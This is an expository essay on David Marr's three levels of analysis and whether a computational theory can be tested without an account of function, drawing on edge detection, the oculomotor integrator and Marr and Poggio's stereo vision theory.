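# Marr's Levels of Analysis and Whether a Computational Theory Can Be Tested Without an Account of Function

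## Marr's three levels and where they came from

Marr's levels of analysis divide the explanation of an information-processing system, such as a brain, calculator or computer program, into three levels: what the system computes and why, what procedure it follows, and what physical parts carry out that procedure. This scheme raises the question of whether evidence can refute a claim about what a system computes if nobody has said what the computation is for.

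David Marr (1945–1980) was a British neuroscientist who took his degrees at Cambridge and did his best-known work, on vision, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He finished most of his book *Vision* in the summer of 1979, and it came out in 1982, after his death from leukemia. Marr introduced the levels in the opening chapter, *The Philosophy and the Approach* (Marr, 1982), with the example of a supermarket cash register. He called them "computational theory", "representation and algorithm" and "hardware implementation". Today they are usually called the computational, algorithmic and implementation levels.

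### A cash register and a Fourier transform

At the computational level, an account of the cash register is a theory of addition. Addition is a mapping, a rule that assigns a single number to every pair of numbers, so (3, 4) goes to 7. The order and grouping of the numbers don't affect the sum, adding zero changes nothing, and every number has an inverse that brings the sum back to zero. All of this holds however anyone writes the numbers down or works out the total. Marr also placed at this level the reason a shop's register should add prices rather than, for instance, multiply them, so the level covers both what is computed and why.

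The algorithmic level covers how the inputs and outputs are represented and which algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, gets from one to the other. To add 37 and 5 in Arabic numerals, a schoolchild starts at the right, adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes 2 and carries 1, then adds the carried 1 to the 3, which gives 42. In binary notation, which builds numbers out of powers of two, the same sum is 100101 + 101, which takes two carries and gives 101010. The symbols and intermediate steps differ, but the numbers being added and their total are the same.

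The choice of representation affects how easy a task is. Arabic numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten but hard to see whether it is a power of two, and binary numerals do the reverse. Roman numerals make multiplication very awkward, which Marr thought was a key reason Roman mathematics never developed far. Even with the same representation, there are usually several algorithms to choose from. One may be faster and another more tolerant of small errors in the data, or one may carry out its steps in series while another carries out many at once.

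The implementation level concerns the physical device. A mechanical register can store each digit as the position of a toothed wheel and carry by turning the next wheel, while an electronic one uses wires and transistors. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm as either. Marr also used the example of a tic-tac-toe machine that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman had built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set. It ran a more or less standard algorithm that cannot lose.

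The register shows one mapping with several notations. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, an MIT working paper, used a more technical example in which the procedures have much less in common. The Fourier transform takes a signal and gives the strengths and phases of the regular waves that add up to it. For a list of N measurements x₀, x₁, …, x_{N−1}, the formula is

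X_k = Σₙ xₙ e^{−2πikn/N},

where n runs from 0 to N − 1 and X_k describes the wave that completes k cycles over the length of the list. Anyone who works through the formula directly needs about N² multiplications. The fast Fourier transform, which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965, splits the list into its even-numbered and odd-numbered entries, transforms each half, combines the results, and applies the same trick to the halves of the halves. The work then grows roughly as N log N. For 1,024 measurements that means something like ten thousand steps where the direct method takes a million.

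The Fourier transform can also be computed optically. Laser light passes through a photographic plate that carries the signal, and a lens focuses the light into a pattern that corresponds to the transform, with every frequency appearing at once. The optical method handles a continuous image and the digital one a list of numbers, but Marr counted both as ways of carrying out the same computation. An engineer's choice between them depends on the equipment available. Fast digital memory, adders and multipliers favor the fast Fourier transform, while a laser and photographic plates favor the optical method.

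### From the fly to *Vision*

Marr developed this scheme after becoming dissatisfied with an earlier approach. In the 1960s many neuroscientists expected to explain perception by recording from single nerve cells. In 1972 the physiologist Horace Barlow stated this expectation as a "dogma": a description of what each cell does, and of how other cells influence it, is enough to understand the nervous system. Marr recalled being "fully caught up in this excitement". In 1969 he had proposed that the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, is a memory for learning motor skills, in which each of 15 million large cells could learn more than 200 patterns. He came to find this theory disappointing even if it was true, because an engineer could not use it to work out how to program a mechanical arm. It implied that a versatile arm would need a large, simple memory at some point, but did not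 explain why or what the memory would contain. He had the same complaint about the search for cells that respond to one particular object, since finding a cell that fires at the sight of a hand does not enable anyone to build a hand detector.

The levels came out of Marr's conversations with Tomaso Poggio, a physicist by training who worked in Tübingen with Werner Reichardt on the visual system of the housefly. In *Visual control of orientation behaviour in the fly* (1976), Reichardt and Poggio chose the fly as a compromise because its information processing was reasonably complex but still allowed exact measurement. They found that the fly turns toward a small moving target according to the sum of two terms, one that depends on where the target lies in its visual field and one on how fast the target moves across it. The fly's steering responds within 21 milliseconds.

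Poggio (2012) recalls in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* that the fly work had distinguished three levels: single cells and circuits, algorithms, and the behavior of the whole animal. He spent three months at MIT in the spring of 1976 and discussed the scheme at length with Marr. Marr insisted on replacing the level of behavior with a level of computation, and Poggio thought he was right.

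Marr's computational level differed from the fly group's top level in content as well as name. Reichardt (1985), in *Computation of Sensory Information by the Visual System of the Fly*, described the group's top level as the study of the system's overall function, its input-output behavior and its logical organization. Much of this can be measured, for example by recording how strongly a fly turns in response to targets at different positions. Marr's level also requires an analysis of the problem that the system solves and an argument that the input-output mapping suits that problem, which a table of measured turns does not provide. The doubt about testing applies to this added content, because observers can check the table by watching flies, but it is less obvious what they should watch to check a claim about the problem.

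The scheme first appeared in print with four levels. Marr and Poggio (1976), in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, an MIT memo dated May, listed the nature of the computation, the algorithms for it, the mechanisms to which an algorithm is committed, and the hardware. They called these levels "nearly independent" and said that the problem determines the computation, the available hardware determines the mechanisms, and the algorithm depends on both the problem and the mechanisms. Marr's working paper of that August used the same four levels, with mechanisms being things like adders, multipliers and memories, and hardware being transistors, diodes, neurons and synapses. By the time of *Vision*, he had combined mechanisms and hardware into one level, leaving the three that textbooks now give.

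Marr's recollection differs a little from Poggio's. Marr wrote that the two of them had reached the idea independently before formulating it together, and that others, including Leon Harmon, were saying something similar. In *Vision*, he used the fly as a well-understood example, but he credited work on machine vision and color with pointing toward the idea. Edwin Land and John McCann had asked how a visual system could separate the color of a surface from changes in the lighting. They noticed that lighting usually changes gradually across a scene while surface color changes sharply at edges, so filtering out the gradual changes leaves the surface color. Marr no longer believed this account of color vision by the time he wrote the book, but he admired its form because it began with a stated problem and a fact about the physical world before turning to procedures and nerve cells.

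Reichardt and Poggio had argued that researchers must study a nervous system at all its levels simultaneously, with findings at the higher levels guiding experiments at the lower ones. According to Poggio, this part of the argument almost disappeared when Marr took up the scheme.

### Starting at the top

In a well-known comparison from *Vision*, Marr wrote that a researcher who looks only at neurons can no more explain perception than someone who looks only at feathers can explain how birds fly. Aerodynamics explains what a wing has to do, and the shape of a feather makes sense only after that. Marr wanted researchers to study perception in the same order. One of his examples was the ganglion cells, which send the retina's output to the brain. Each responds to light in a small circular patch of the image, with a center and a surround that have opposite effects. Anatomy can show how the wiring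 produces this response. But Marr thought one needed the mathematics of detecting changes in an image at a given scale to explain why the patches are circular and why the center and surround have the sizes they do.

That mathematics can be written as ∇²G ∗ I, where I is the image, G is a bell-shaped blur that smooths it, and ∇² picks out places where the brightness changes unevenly. *In Defense of the Approach*, a later chapter of Marr's (1982) book written as a dialogue with a sceptic, sets the formula beside a cross-section of the retina and the circuit diagram of a silicon chip that the Hughes Research Laboratories had built to do the filtering at television rates. Marr took all three to describe essentially the same thing. He granted that a physiologist would want to know how the retina does the filtering, and that a chemist who studies receptors might not recognize the retina in the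 formula.

Marr started at the computational level because he thought the computations behind perception depend more on the problems perception has to solve than on the hardware that solves them. If so, a researcher who knows the problem has a better chance of understanding the algorithm than one who knows only the circuit. This is persuasive advice about where to look first, but it does not by itself give researchers a way to find out that they have misidentified the problem.

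### Loose coupling and the question of testing

Marr described the levels as "coupled, but only loosely". Hardware has some influence on the choice of algorithm. Brains can form many connections easily because nerve fibers grow individually and in three dimensions, so parallel procedures suit them, while serial procedures suited the conventional computers of the 1970s. But each level leaves a wide choice at the level below, and some phenomena are best explained at a particular level. The afterimage of a light bulb is mostly a matter of the eye's physical mechanism. An explanation of the Necker cube, a line drawing that flips between two orientations, has to include the two solid shapes consistent with the drawing, regardless of the neural details.

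Loose coupling lets theorists make progress at one level before the others are ready, but it also makes a computational theory harder to test. Suppose a researcher proposes that a patch of brain tissue computes a Fourier transform using the fast algorithm, and recordings then show no sign of the splitting into even and odd entries. The recordings are evidence against the proposed algorithm, but not against the claim that the tissue computes the transform, because other procedures yield the same outputs. Evidence against the next procedure wouldn't count against that claim either. Something like this happened in Marr's own work on stereo vision, where he and Poggio replaced one algorithm with another because of experimental evidence but kept the computational theory.

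Love (2015), in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, argues from such cases that a scientist's preferred level determines what counts as evidence for or against a theory. Scientists who work only at the computational level set aside evidence from physiology, brain imaging and reaction times, and Love considers the resulting theories under-constrained and somewhat arbitrary. Love is criticizing a later version of the computational level, in which the mapping has to be the best possible solution to the problem, but the point about discarded evidence also applies to Marr's version.

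Marr thought the levels were only loosely coupled, but he allowed that facts about neurons could count against a computational theory. When the sceptic in the dialogue asks whether the levels are really independent, Marr answers "Not really", though he adds that the task alone determines the computational theory. The sceptic then suggests that a process might have two theories, one superior and one inferior, and that neural networks might manage only the inferior one. Marr agrees that this could happen and suspects that it already has. For example, a computer can solve the equations for recovering an object's shape from its shading in simple cases, but they may be unreasonably hard for neurons. People are rather bad at the task and may rely on crude assumptions. The limits of the hardware can therefore rule out some candidates for the mapping the brain computes, though they are unlikely to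 rule out a theory that many kinds of circuit could carry out.

The philosopher Karl Popper put the question of when evidence counts against a theory at the center of his account of science. In 1919 he was struck by how easily the followers of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler explained everything with their psychological theories. Popper (1957), in *Science*, imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child, and found that either theory accounted for both men equally well. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that starlight bends as it passes the sun, and the eclipse photographs of 1919 might have shown that it does not. Popper concluded that a good theory forbids certain things to happen, and that a theory no conceivable event could refute is not scientific. This requirement is called falsifiability. He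 added that defenders of a theory can always rescue it from a bad result by adding an auxiliary assumption that explains the result away, but that doing so weakens the theory's scientific standing. The encyclopedia article *Karl Popper* explains that he also accepted that, in practice, a single contrary observation rarely settles the matter, because the observation may itself be wrong.

Marr accepted a standard of this kind. He wrote that experiment might show the stereo theory to be false as a model of human psychology, and that "part of its value is that it can be". In *From Marr's Vision to the Problem of Human Intelligence*, Poggio (2021) went further, doubting that the levels strictly apply to the brain and calling for models whose falsifiable predictions extend down to circuits and the physics of cells. Such models would tighten the coupling between levels that Marr had left loose.

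The claim that a cash register adds seems to meet Popper's demand easily, because it rules out the register showing 8 after someone keys in 3 and 4, whatever wheels or transistors are inside. But to test the claim, an observer must know which key presses and which marks on the display stand for which numbers. If the display shows 8, the observer must also decide whether the machine computes something other than addition or is a broken adding machine.

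## What a system computes and what the computation is for

Whether a machine is working correctly depends on what it is for. A cash register that shows 8 for 3 and 4 is broken if it is used in a shop, but the same mechanism would be working correctly if a teacher had built it to demonstrate the rule "add the two numbers, then add one". Marr treated what a system computes and why that computation suits the job as separate arguments, and a researcher can be right about one and wrong about the other.

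A bare computational theory is a claim that a system computes a certain mapping, with no account of the system's job. A functional account adds the system's task, the environment it works in and what counts as success. Marr's description of the housefly includes all of these. The mapping is the steering rule that Reichardt and Poggio measured, and the task is to catch up with another fly. The environment matters because the fly's eye measures only angles, which can't distinguish a small, nearby target from a large, distant one. The fly's steering suits a target a few inches away, so it would fail to intercept an elephant at a hundred yards. As for success, flies sometimes waste energy chasing falling leaves, but Marr thought they had enough to spare.

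A functional account doesn't need an optimality claim, which says that a system's behavior is the best or nearly the best solution to its problem. The fly's steering, for example, is good enough for the life it leads, and nobody has to show that it is the best possible. Marr blurred this a little when he wrote that a computational theory could show a computation to be "optimal in some sense" or sure to work. In *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, Shagrir and Bechtel require the "why" to show only that the mapping has a basis in the world where the system operates, a standard that a rule of thumb can meet even if it fails under some conditions.

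### Three meanings of "function"

Arguments about Marr are easy to misread because "function" can mean a mapping, a causal role or a purpose. In mathematics, a function is a mapping, such as addition, and has no purpose in itself. The philosopher Frances Egan uses this mathematical sense when she writes of "function-theoretic" explanation. She distinguishes it from causal role in a note in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms* (2017).

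The causal-role meaning of "function" comes from Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975), where a part's function is what it contributes to something the larger system can do. *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* sets out the formal definition, in which a part has a function only relative to an account of some capacity of the whole. The heart functions as a pump relative to an account of how blood carries oxygen around the body, and as a noisemaker relative to an account of how doctors diagnose a faulty valve by listening to the chest.

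Most people would say that the heart is for pumping and that the noise is a side effect. In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright explained the difference through history, arguing that hearts are there because they pump and not because they make noise. Ruth Millikan developed a related theory, which her paper *In Defense of Proper Functions* distinguishes from attempts to analyze how people use the word "function". For Millikan, the heart's function depends on what earlier hearts did that helped their owners survive and reproduce. A deformed heart that can't pump still has pumping as its function, which is why a doctor can call it defective. With machines, a designer's intentions can play the part that natural selection plays with hearts.

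These approaches can be combined. In *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, Ron McClamrock agrees with Cummins that functional analysis mainly aims to explain what a system can do, not why a part is present, but suggests that considering the part's history would solve some of the problems with such explanations.

The three meanings require different evidence. A bare computational theory needs only the mapping. Switching off part of a brain or an artificial network can reveal the part's causal role in whatever the experimenter measures, but saying that the part has malfunctioned requires an account of its purpose. An optimality claim needs a task and a measure of success. These may come from a person's goals in a theory of choice, and from survival and reproduction in a theory of perception. Whether natural selection produced the behavior is a further, historical question. People also rely on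 history, much as Wright and Millikan do, when they predict what a trained network will do from its training objective, which is the quantity that training adjusts the network to improve.

### Finding edges

Marr's theory of edge detection gives an unusually well-developed account of why the computation is done. In *Theory of Edge Detection*, Marr and Hildreth (1980) treated an image as an array of brightness values and asked how to find the places where brightness changes. In the row 10, 10, 12, 18, 20, 20, the steps between neighboring values are 0, 2, 6, 2, 0, and the changes in those steps are 2, 4, −4, −2. This last list switches from positive to negative where brightness rises fastest, between 12 and 18. Marr and Hildreth called such a switch a zero-crossing.

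In a real image, brightness changes at many scales, from the weave of a curtain to its folds, so they first blurred the image by a chosen amount. They wanted a blur that averages only nearby points and also keeps only a narrow range of scales. These aims conflict, and G, the blur in Marr's formula for the retina, is mathematically the best compromise between them. They then applied ∇², which adds the rate of change of the steps in the horizontal direction to the same quantity in the vertical direction. A single filter does both jobs:

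∇²G = −(1/πσ⁴)(1 − r²/2σ²) e^(−r²/2σ²),

where r is the distance from the center of the filter and σ sets the amount of blur. The filter gives the middle of a small patch a negative weight and the ring around it a positive one. It works for edges at any angle, which saves computing a separate derivative for each direction, provided that brightness varies fairly evenly along the edge.

The description so far covers only what the system computes. Marr insisted that calling zero-crossings edges requires an argument, because "edge" suggests a physical boundary and a zero-crossing is only a feature of some numbers. His and Hildreth's argument starts with the causes of changes in brightness, which are shadows and other differences in lighting, changes in a surface's angle or distance, and changes in how much light the surface reflects. Nearly all of these occur at a definite place. The visible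 world consists of contours, creases, scratches and marks, with very few waves that spread out and overlap.

If that is so, a physical boundary should usually produce a zero-crossing in the same place whether the blur is fine or coarse. Marr and Hildreth therefore proposed that when filters of at least two sizes give zero-crossings with the same position and angle, those zero-crossings have a single physical cause. They allowed for exceptions. A coarse filter blurs together the two sides of a thin bar, and a shadow that falls exactly along a change in a surface's color may be impossible to separate from that change.

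They also tried other filters on the same images. One that kept a strictly limited range of scales produced echoes beside strong edges, and the echoes corresponded to nothing in the scene. A cruder filter with square sides found relatively few zero-crossings because it averaged out changes across too wide a range of scales. These mappings are as legitimate mathematically as ∇²G, but they are worse at finding edges in our world. If light varied everywhere like ripples on a pond, a retina could compute ∇²G perfectly and its zero-crossings would mark nothing in particular. Shagrir and Bechtel make the same point about depth perception by imagining a world in which every surface is spiky.

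Marr thought that a picture of Abraham Lincoln showed the visual system relying on this fact about the world. Leon Harmon had reduced a portrait to a coarse grid of gray squares, and without squinting, people see mainly the squares. Coarse filters pick up an approximate face, but the fine filters already account for what the coarse ones find. When Harmon and Bela Julesz removed the middle range of detail, people saw Lincoln behind a grid. Marr's explanation was that the fine and coarse zero-crossings no longer matched, so the visual system treated them as two different physical things. The formula for a single filter doesn't predict this, because it doesn't specify how the brain combines filters of different sizes.

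### Holding the eyes still

Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, take an example from outside visual perception. When the eyes jump to a new target, the brain produces a brief signal that codes how fast they should move. To keep them on the target afterward, the muscles need a lasting signal that codes where the eyes should point. A network in the brainstem gets from velocity to position by adding up the velocity over time, which is mathematical integration:

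E(t) = E(0) + ∫₀ᵗ v(s) ds.

Here E is eye position and v is velocity. If the input is a velocity of 200 degrees per second for a twentieth of a second, the output should change by 10 degrees and stay there. In cats, monkeys and goldfish, the network for horizontal eye movements appears to lie in two small clusters of cells. Egan notes that people can hold their eyes still for twenty seconds or more in complete darkness, when the brain can't use vision to work out their position, so it must be storing it.

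The network integrates eye-velocity signals because the distance any object moves is the integral of its velocity. The result is the signal for the eye's new position. Multiplying the signals together or breaking them into factors would send the eyes to the wrong place.

The same fact helped researchers identify the mapping. Recordings had shown that the network turns velocity signals into position signals, and theorists who knew how velocity and position are related quickly concluded that it integrates. The inference is reasonable, but it assumes that the network performs its function well. A network whose stored position slowly faded would also turn velocity signals into something like position signals. To distinguish this network from an accurate integrator, an experimenter has to measure how long the output lasts after the input stops.

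### What belongs to the computational level

Marr explained the computational level mainly through examples, and philosophers disagree about what it contains. On the reading that Shagrir and Bechtel call standard, the level only states the task to be explained, such as turning information about light into information about edges, and the explanation begins with the algorithm. William Ramsey holds this view, and Daniel Dennett, who read Marr in a similar way, thought the level's name misleading. This reading is sensible, because researchers must establish that the visual system finds edges before they can explain how, and establishing this doesn't explain how. But physiologists knew that some cells in the visual cortex respond to lines at particular angles long before Marr had a theory of why. If the top level only stated the task, it would have no place for Marr and Hildreth's reasons for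 choosing their filter. Those reasons don't belong at the lower levels either, since they concern neither a step-by-step procedure nor neurons.

Egan characterizes a computation by its mathematics. A device that computes ∇²G belongs to a well-understood family of filters whether its inputs stand for light, sound or nothing at all. Egan treats talk about what the signals represent as a gloss that helps people connect the mathematics to abilities they already recognize, such as seeing an edge. This reading explains why recognizing a familiar mapping is so informative. Someone who learns that a network is an integrator can predict its output for inputs that nobody has tried. Egan also distinguishes computing a mapping from fitting one. Kepler's laws describe the motion of the planets, but the planets don't compute them, whereas the brainstem network holds the eyes still by computing an integral.

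Shagrir and Bechtel accept much of this as an account of the "what" but object that Egan neglects the "why". The objection has less force against Egan's 2017 paper, which states that computing ∇²G helps an organism to see only in some environments and that any explanation of vision must include facts about the environment. In a note, Egan places those facts at Marr's top level. The remaining difference is fairly small. Egan treats the environment as a necessary supplement to a self-contained mathematical description, while Shagrir and Bechtel treat it as half of the theory.

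Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver read the computational level as a sketch of a mechanism, meaning an account of how a system's parts produce its behavior, with many of the parts still missing. They distinguish explanation from description. Several models may reproduce the same behavior, but in their view a model explains it only to the extent that it captures the actual causes. This standard gives neuroscientists a clear reason to keep looking inside the system, which they might lack if a good mathematical description counted as a finished explanation.

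David Kaplan turned this idea into a stricter rule: the variables in an explanatory model must correspond to parts of the mechanism. Egan uses the eye-movement integrator to argue against the rule. In Sebastian Seung's model of the integrator, every unit in the network connects to every other, and any unit can receive incoming signals. The network has a line of stable states, one for each eye position. A signal pushes the network off this line, and it settles at a new point on the line. Eye position therefore corresponds to the state of the whole network, not to any part of it. Kaplan could relax the rule to allow for states of the whole mechanism, but Egan replies that the rule would then require only that some neural hardware carries out the computation, which nobody doubts.

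Anna-Mari Rusanen and Otto Lappi think that the sketch reading also misses top-down explanations. In *The Limits of Mechanistic Explanation in Neurocognitive Sciences*, they accept that one can explain why a connection between two neurons changes in a certain way by saying that the change stores a value the computation needs. Piccinini and Craver are right that a complete explanation includes the system's parts. But Marr and Hildreth's argument about shadows and scratches concerns the world in front of the eye, and no amount of detail about the retina would complete it.

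Piccinini gave a simpler account of Marr's computational level in a blog post, *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*. He wrote that it specifies what a system does, just as we might say that the lungs exchange oxygen for carbon dioxide. He took Marr to specify only the mapping from inputs to outputs. Basileios Kroustallis objected in a comment that Marr also brings in physical constraints from outside the system and tries to prove that they are necessary and sufficient for the process.

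Shagrir and Bechtel make these outside constraints central. In *Marr on Computational-Level Theories*, Shagrir (2010) argued that the "why" explains why a mapping is suitable by showing that relations among cells resemble relations among the things the cells represent. The integrator fits this idea very well, because the network's output is related to its input as eye position is to eye velocity. Edges fit it more loosely, because brightness often, but not always, changes sharply at a boundary. Bechtel and Shagrir acknowledge that Marr never discussed such a resemblance. His shop example hardly involves one, because the rules that make addition the right way to charge customers are conventions about fair bills. Bechtel and Shagrir's broader claim, that the "why" ties the mapping to facts outside the device, has strong support in Marr's text and doesn't depend on resemblance.

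These readings may differ so much because the word "level" covers two kinds of change, as McClamrock (1991) pointed out in *Marr's Three Levels*. One is a change of grain, as when an engineer describes logic gates instead of the individual transistors that form them. The other is a change of context. In a carburetor, the same air valve is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them. Calling it a throttle doesn't change the size of the thing described or the amount of detail, but it does take the valve's surroundings into account. Marr's step from the algorithmic to the computational level makes both changes, since it drops the details of the procedure and brings in the task. A philosopher who concentrates on grain will see the computational level as an abstract description of the device, while one who concentrates on context will see it as a description of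 the device's job.

McClamrock addressed the problem by treating Marr's levels as three kinds of question that one can ask at any grain of description. One can describe a computer at many grains, from circuits through machine code to a program in a language such as LISP. At each grain, one can ask what procedure is running, what it contributes to the larger system, and what carries out its basic steps.

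### The same integrator in another job

McClamrock's valve suggests a test for the distinction between "what" and "why". Suppose an engineer moves the eye-movement integrator into an animal's navigation system, where it receives walking speed and its output gives the animal its distance from home along a straight path. Such a device would be useful to real animals, since the Tunisian desert ant finds its nest by tracking its displacement from it. The network still integrates its input over time, so the bare computational theory is as true as before. But the functional account has changed completely. The task is now to get home, the relevant fact about the world is that distance walked is the integral of walking speed, and success means ending up near the nest. Egan would say that the mathematical theory is the same and only the facts added to it are new, while Shagrir and Bechtel would say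 that half of the computational theory has changed.

The separation becomes less clean if the integrator leaks. Suppose that its stored value fades, so that

dE/dt = v − E/τ,

with τ equal to 20 seconds. For the eyes this hardly matters. People move their eyes about three times a second, and in a third of a second an eye turned 10 degrees to the side would drift back by less than 0.2 degrees. For the walking animal it is ruinous. After a minute at one meter per second the animal has gone 60 meters, but the integrator registers 19, and however long the walk lasts the reading never gets past 20. In some jobs the leak would even help. If the output warns an animal that it has been overexerting itself, the last few seconds of effort should count for more than effort an hour ago, and a perfect integrator would go on sounding the alarm long after the animal had rested.

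The equation with the leak describes the network correctly in all these jobs. Saying simply that the network integrates is an idealization, and whether it is acceptable depends on which errors matter. McClamrock makes a similar point about adding machines. One that goes wrong only with enormous numbers still counts as an adder, but one that goes wrong with any total above 7 probably doesn't, and there may be no general rule for where to draw the line. An exact mapping therefore depends less on a functional account than the simplified mappings scientists usually propose.

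The leak also raises a difficulty for Egan's view of mistakes. Egan holds that a mathematical description gives a standard of correctness, so that if a hand overshoots a cup, one can say that the motor system miscalculated the distance. But whether the leaky network makes an error depends on whether it should compute a perfect integral or a fading one. Egan deals with malfunction by appealing to how a system behaves in normal conditions, as opposed to when its owner is drunk, for example. The network leaks in normal conditions too, however, so one needs to know what it is for to call the leak an error.

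### Behavior without the "why"

Some recent authors still equate Marr's computational level with behavior. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for assessing whether AI systems are conscious, and they match the computational level to their "behavioural" level. They describe this level both as the mapping from inputs to outputs and as the system's goal, with sorting a list of names as an example. They divide Marr's implementation level into three levels. One of these, at the other end of their scale from the behavioural level, is the relation between an organism and its environment.

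Chandaria and colleagues present Marr's levels as successive coarse-grainings, each of which groups together things that differ only in details one wants to ignore. Grouping all the devices that sort a list by the same procedure gives an algorithm, and grouping all the algorithms that sort lists gives the input-output mapping. So the physical details of a device fix its algorithm, and its algorithm fixes what it computes. This works well for what a system computes but not for why, because the integrator that moves the eyes and an exact copy in a walking animal share every internal detail but have different tasks. They could reply that a full physical description includes the surroundings, as their broadest level does, but grouping systems by their inputs and outputs to reach the top level would discard the surroundings again.

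The omission may do little harm when the aim is to classify theories of consciousness, since behaviorists hold that only inputs and outputs matter. It does more harm when the aim is to judge how well a system works. A complete record of the inputs and outputs of the walking animal's integrator would show the leak and its exact rate, but not whether the leak is a fault.

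## What experiments can refute: the case of stereo vision

Marr and Poggio's theory of stereo vision includes the system's purpose from the start, unlike a record of inputs and outputs. It consists of a task, two facts about the physical world, two rules based on those facts, and a procedure that applies the rules. When an experiment contradicts the theory, researchers can ask which of these parts is wrong.

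### Matching two images

Because the eyes are a few centimeters apart, an object appears at slightly different positions in the left and right images. This difference in position, or disparity, depends on the object's distance, and stereo vision is the ability to judge depth from it. Two objects at nearly the same distance have a relative disparity of roughly

δ ≈ aΔz/z²,

where a is the distance between the eyes, z is the distance to the objects and Δz is the difference in depth between them. If the eyes are 6.5 cm apart, two objects a meter away that differ in depth by one centimeter have a disparity of about 2 minutes of arc. A minute of arc is a sixtieth of a degree.

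Marr and Poggio (1976), in *Cooperative Computation of Stereo Disparity*, divided the task into three steps: choose a location on a surface in one image, find the same location in the other, and measure the disparity. The second step is the hard one, as Bela Julesz had shown with random-dot stereograms, pairs of images that look like meaningless dots to either eye alone. The two images are identical except that some patches of dots are shifted sideways, and a person who views the pair with both eyes sees those patches at a different depth. The dots all look alike, so any dot in one image could match many in the other. With four dots in a row in each eye, 12 of the 16 possible matches are false.

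Marr and Poggio relied on two facts about the world to eliminate the false matches. The first is that a point on a surface is in only one place at a time. This gives the uniqueness rule, that each item in an image gets at most one disparity. The second is that matter holds together in objects, whose surfaces are generally smooth compared with their distance from the viewer. This gives the continuity rule, that disparity varies smoothly almost everywhere, because the edges of objects take up only a small part of an image.

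The rules make sense only if the items being matched are on physical surfaces. Marr and Poggio gave the example of a goldfish in a bowl. The brightness at one point in the image may come partly from the fish and partly from the glass, so it has no single location in space. A sharp change in brightness usually comes from one or the other. They therefore proposed matching edges, blobs and the ends of lines instead of raw brightness values.

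### The 1976 network

Marr and Poggio turned the two rules into a network of simple cells. Imagine a grid with positions in the left image along one side and positions in the right image along the other. Each crossing is a possible match and has its own cell. Cells with the same disparity lie along a diagonal, which becomes a flat layer when the images have two dimensions. The procedure has these steps:

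1. Switch on every cell whose two image positions both contain a dot. This includes all the false matches.
2. For each cell, count the active cells near it in the same layer. This excitation applies the continuity rule.
3. Subtract a penalty for each active cell on the same line of sight from either eye. These cells are rivals that claim the same dot, so this inhibition applies the uniqueness rule.
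4. Add 1 if the cell was on at the start.
5. Switch the cell on if the total reaches a threshold, and off if it doesn't.
6. Update all the cells together in this way until they stop changing.

In symbols, the state of a cell at position (x, y) and disparity d after n + 1 updates is

Cₙ₊₁(x, y, d) = σ[Σ_S Cₙ − ε Σ_O Cₙ + C₀(x, y, d)].

C is 1 if a cell is on and 0 if it is off. S is the cell's neighborhood within its layer, O is the set of rivals along the two lines of sight, and ε is the penalty for each active rival. The function σ compares the total with the threshold.

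A small example can be worked by hand. Suppose the left eye sees dots at positions 1, 2 and 4, and the right eye sees the same dots one step over, at 2, 3 and 5. Subtracting the left position from the right gives the disparity of each possible match:

| | Right 2 | Right 3 | Right 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Left 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Left 4 | −2 | −1 | 1 |

In this example, each cell receives support from all other active cells with the same disparity, the penalty is ½ and the threshold is 1. Every match starts with four rivals, two in its row and two in its column. Each correct match has a disparity of 1 and gets support from the other two, so its total is 2 − 4 × ½ + 1 = 1 and it stays on. A false match has no support, so its total is 0 − 4 × ½ + 1 = −1 and it switches off. In the second update, the correct matches have no active rivals and their totals rise to 3. Each false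 match has two active rivals and a total of 0, so it stays off, and the network has settled.

The real network had seven layers, neighborhoods five cells across, a penalty of 2 and a threshold of 3. Given a stereogram with dots in half the positions, it settled on the correct shape, a stack of squares like an upside-down wedding cake, after 14 updates. It worked at dot densities from 50 percent to below 10 percent, and at 5 percent if the threshold could adjust to the number of active cells. It could also tell a circle from an octagon. In one stereogram, the dots in the two images matched at the border of a square but became unrelated toward its center. People see the center shimmer, and the network's output there was unstable.

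These results show that the two rules are enough to solve such patterns, but not that the brain uses this network, and Marr and Poggio did not claim that it does. They thought only physiology could clearly settle whether the brain has many layers of cells tuned to different disparities, as their algorithm requires, or just three broad groups, for near, far and zero disparity.

### A new algorithm for the same task

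Three years later, *A computational theory of human stereo vision* (Marr and Poggio, 1979) kept the task and both rules but proposed a different algorithm for human vision. Networks like the first one can in principle solve a stereogram without eye movements, but eye movements seem to be important for people. Some people can also fuse a stereogram when one image is 15 percent larger than the other, or when one is badly out of focus, and the earlier algorithms didn't explain this. Those algorithms also hadn't been shown to work on natural images.

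The new algorithm filters each image at four scales and matches the zero-crossings, which mark sharp changes in brightness in Marr's theory of edge detection. A coarse filter produces widely spaced zero-crossings, so the algorithm can search a wide range of disparities with little risk of a false match, but the depth estimates are crude. A fine filter gives precise estimates, but only over a small range. The algorithm therefore uses coarse matches to move the eyes until the disparities fall within the fine filters' range, and it stores the depths in a memory as the eyes move.

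If w is the width of a filter's central region, a search for matches within w/2 on either side of zero disparity has less than a 5 percent chance of finding a false one. Extending the search to w on either side leaves about half the matches ambiguous, mostly between one nearer than the point where the eyes are aimed and one farther away. The algorithm picks the one that agrees with nearby unambiguous matches.

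Marr and Poggio gave each of their predictions one to three stars. The failure of a three-star prediction would disprove the theory, but some remnant of it could survive the failure of a one-star prediction. One three-star prediction was that, with the eyes still and looking straight at the target, people could fuse disparities of up to 12 minutes of arc in either direction, or possibly 20, when the largest filters were active. An earlier study had found limits of 10 to 14 minutes with small flashed lines, and another had achieved fusion at 18 minutes with large dots. These figures fit the prediction, although it is fairly loose because it allows a limit anywhere from 12 to 20 minutes.

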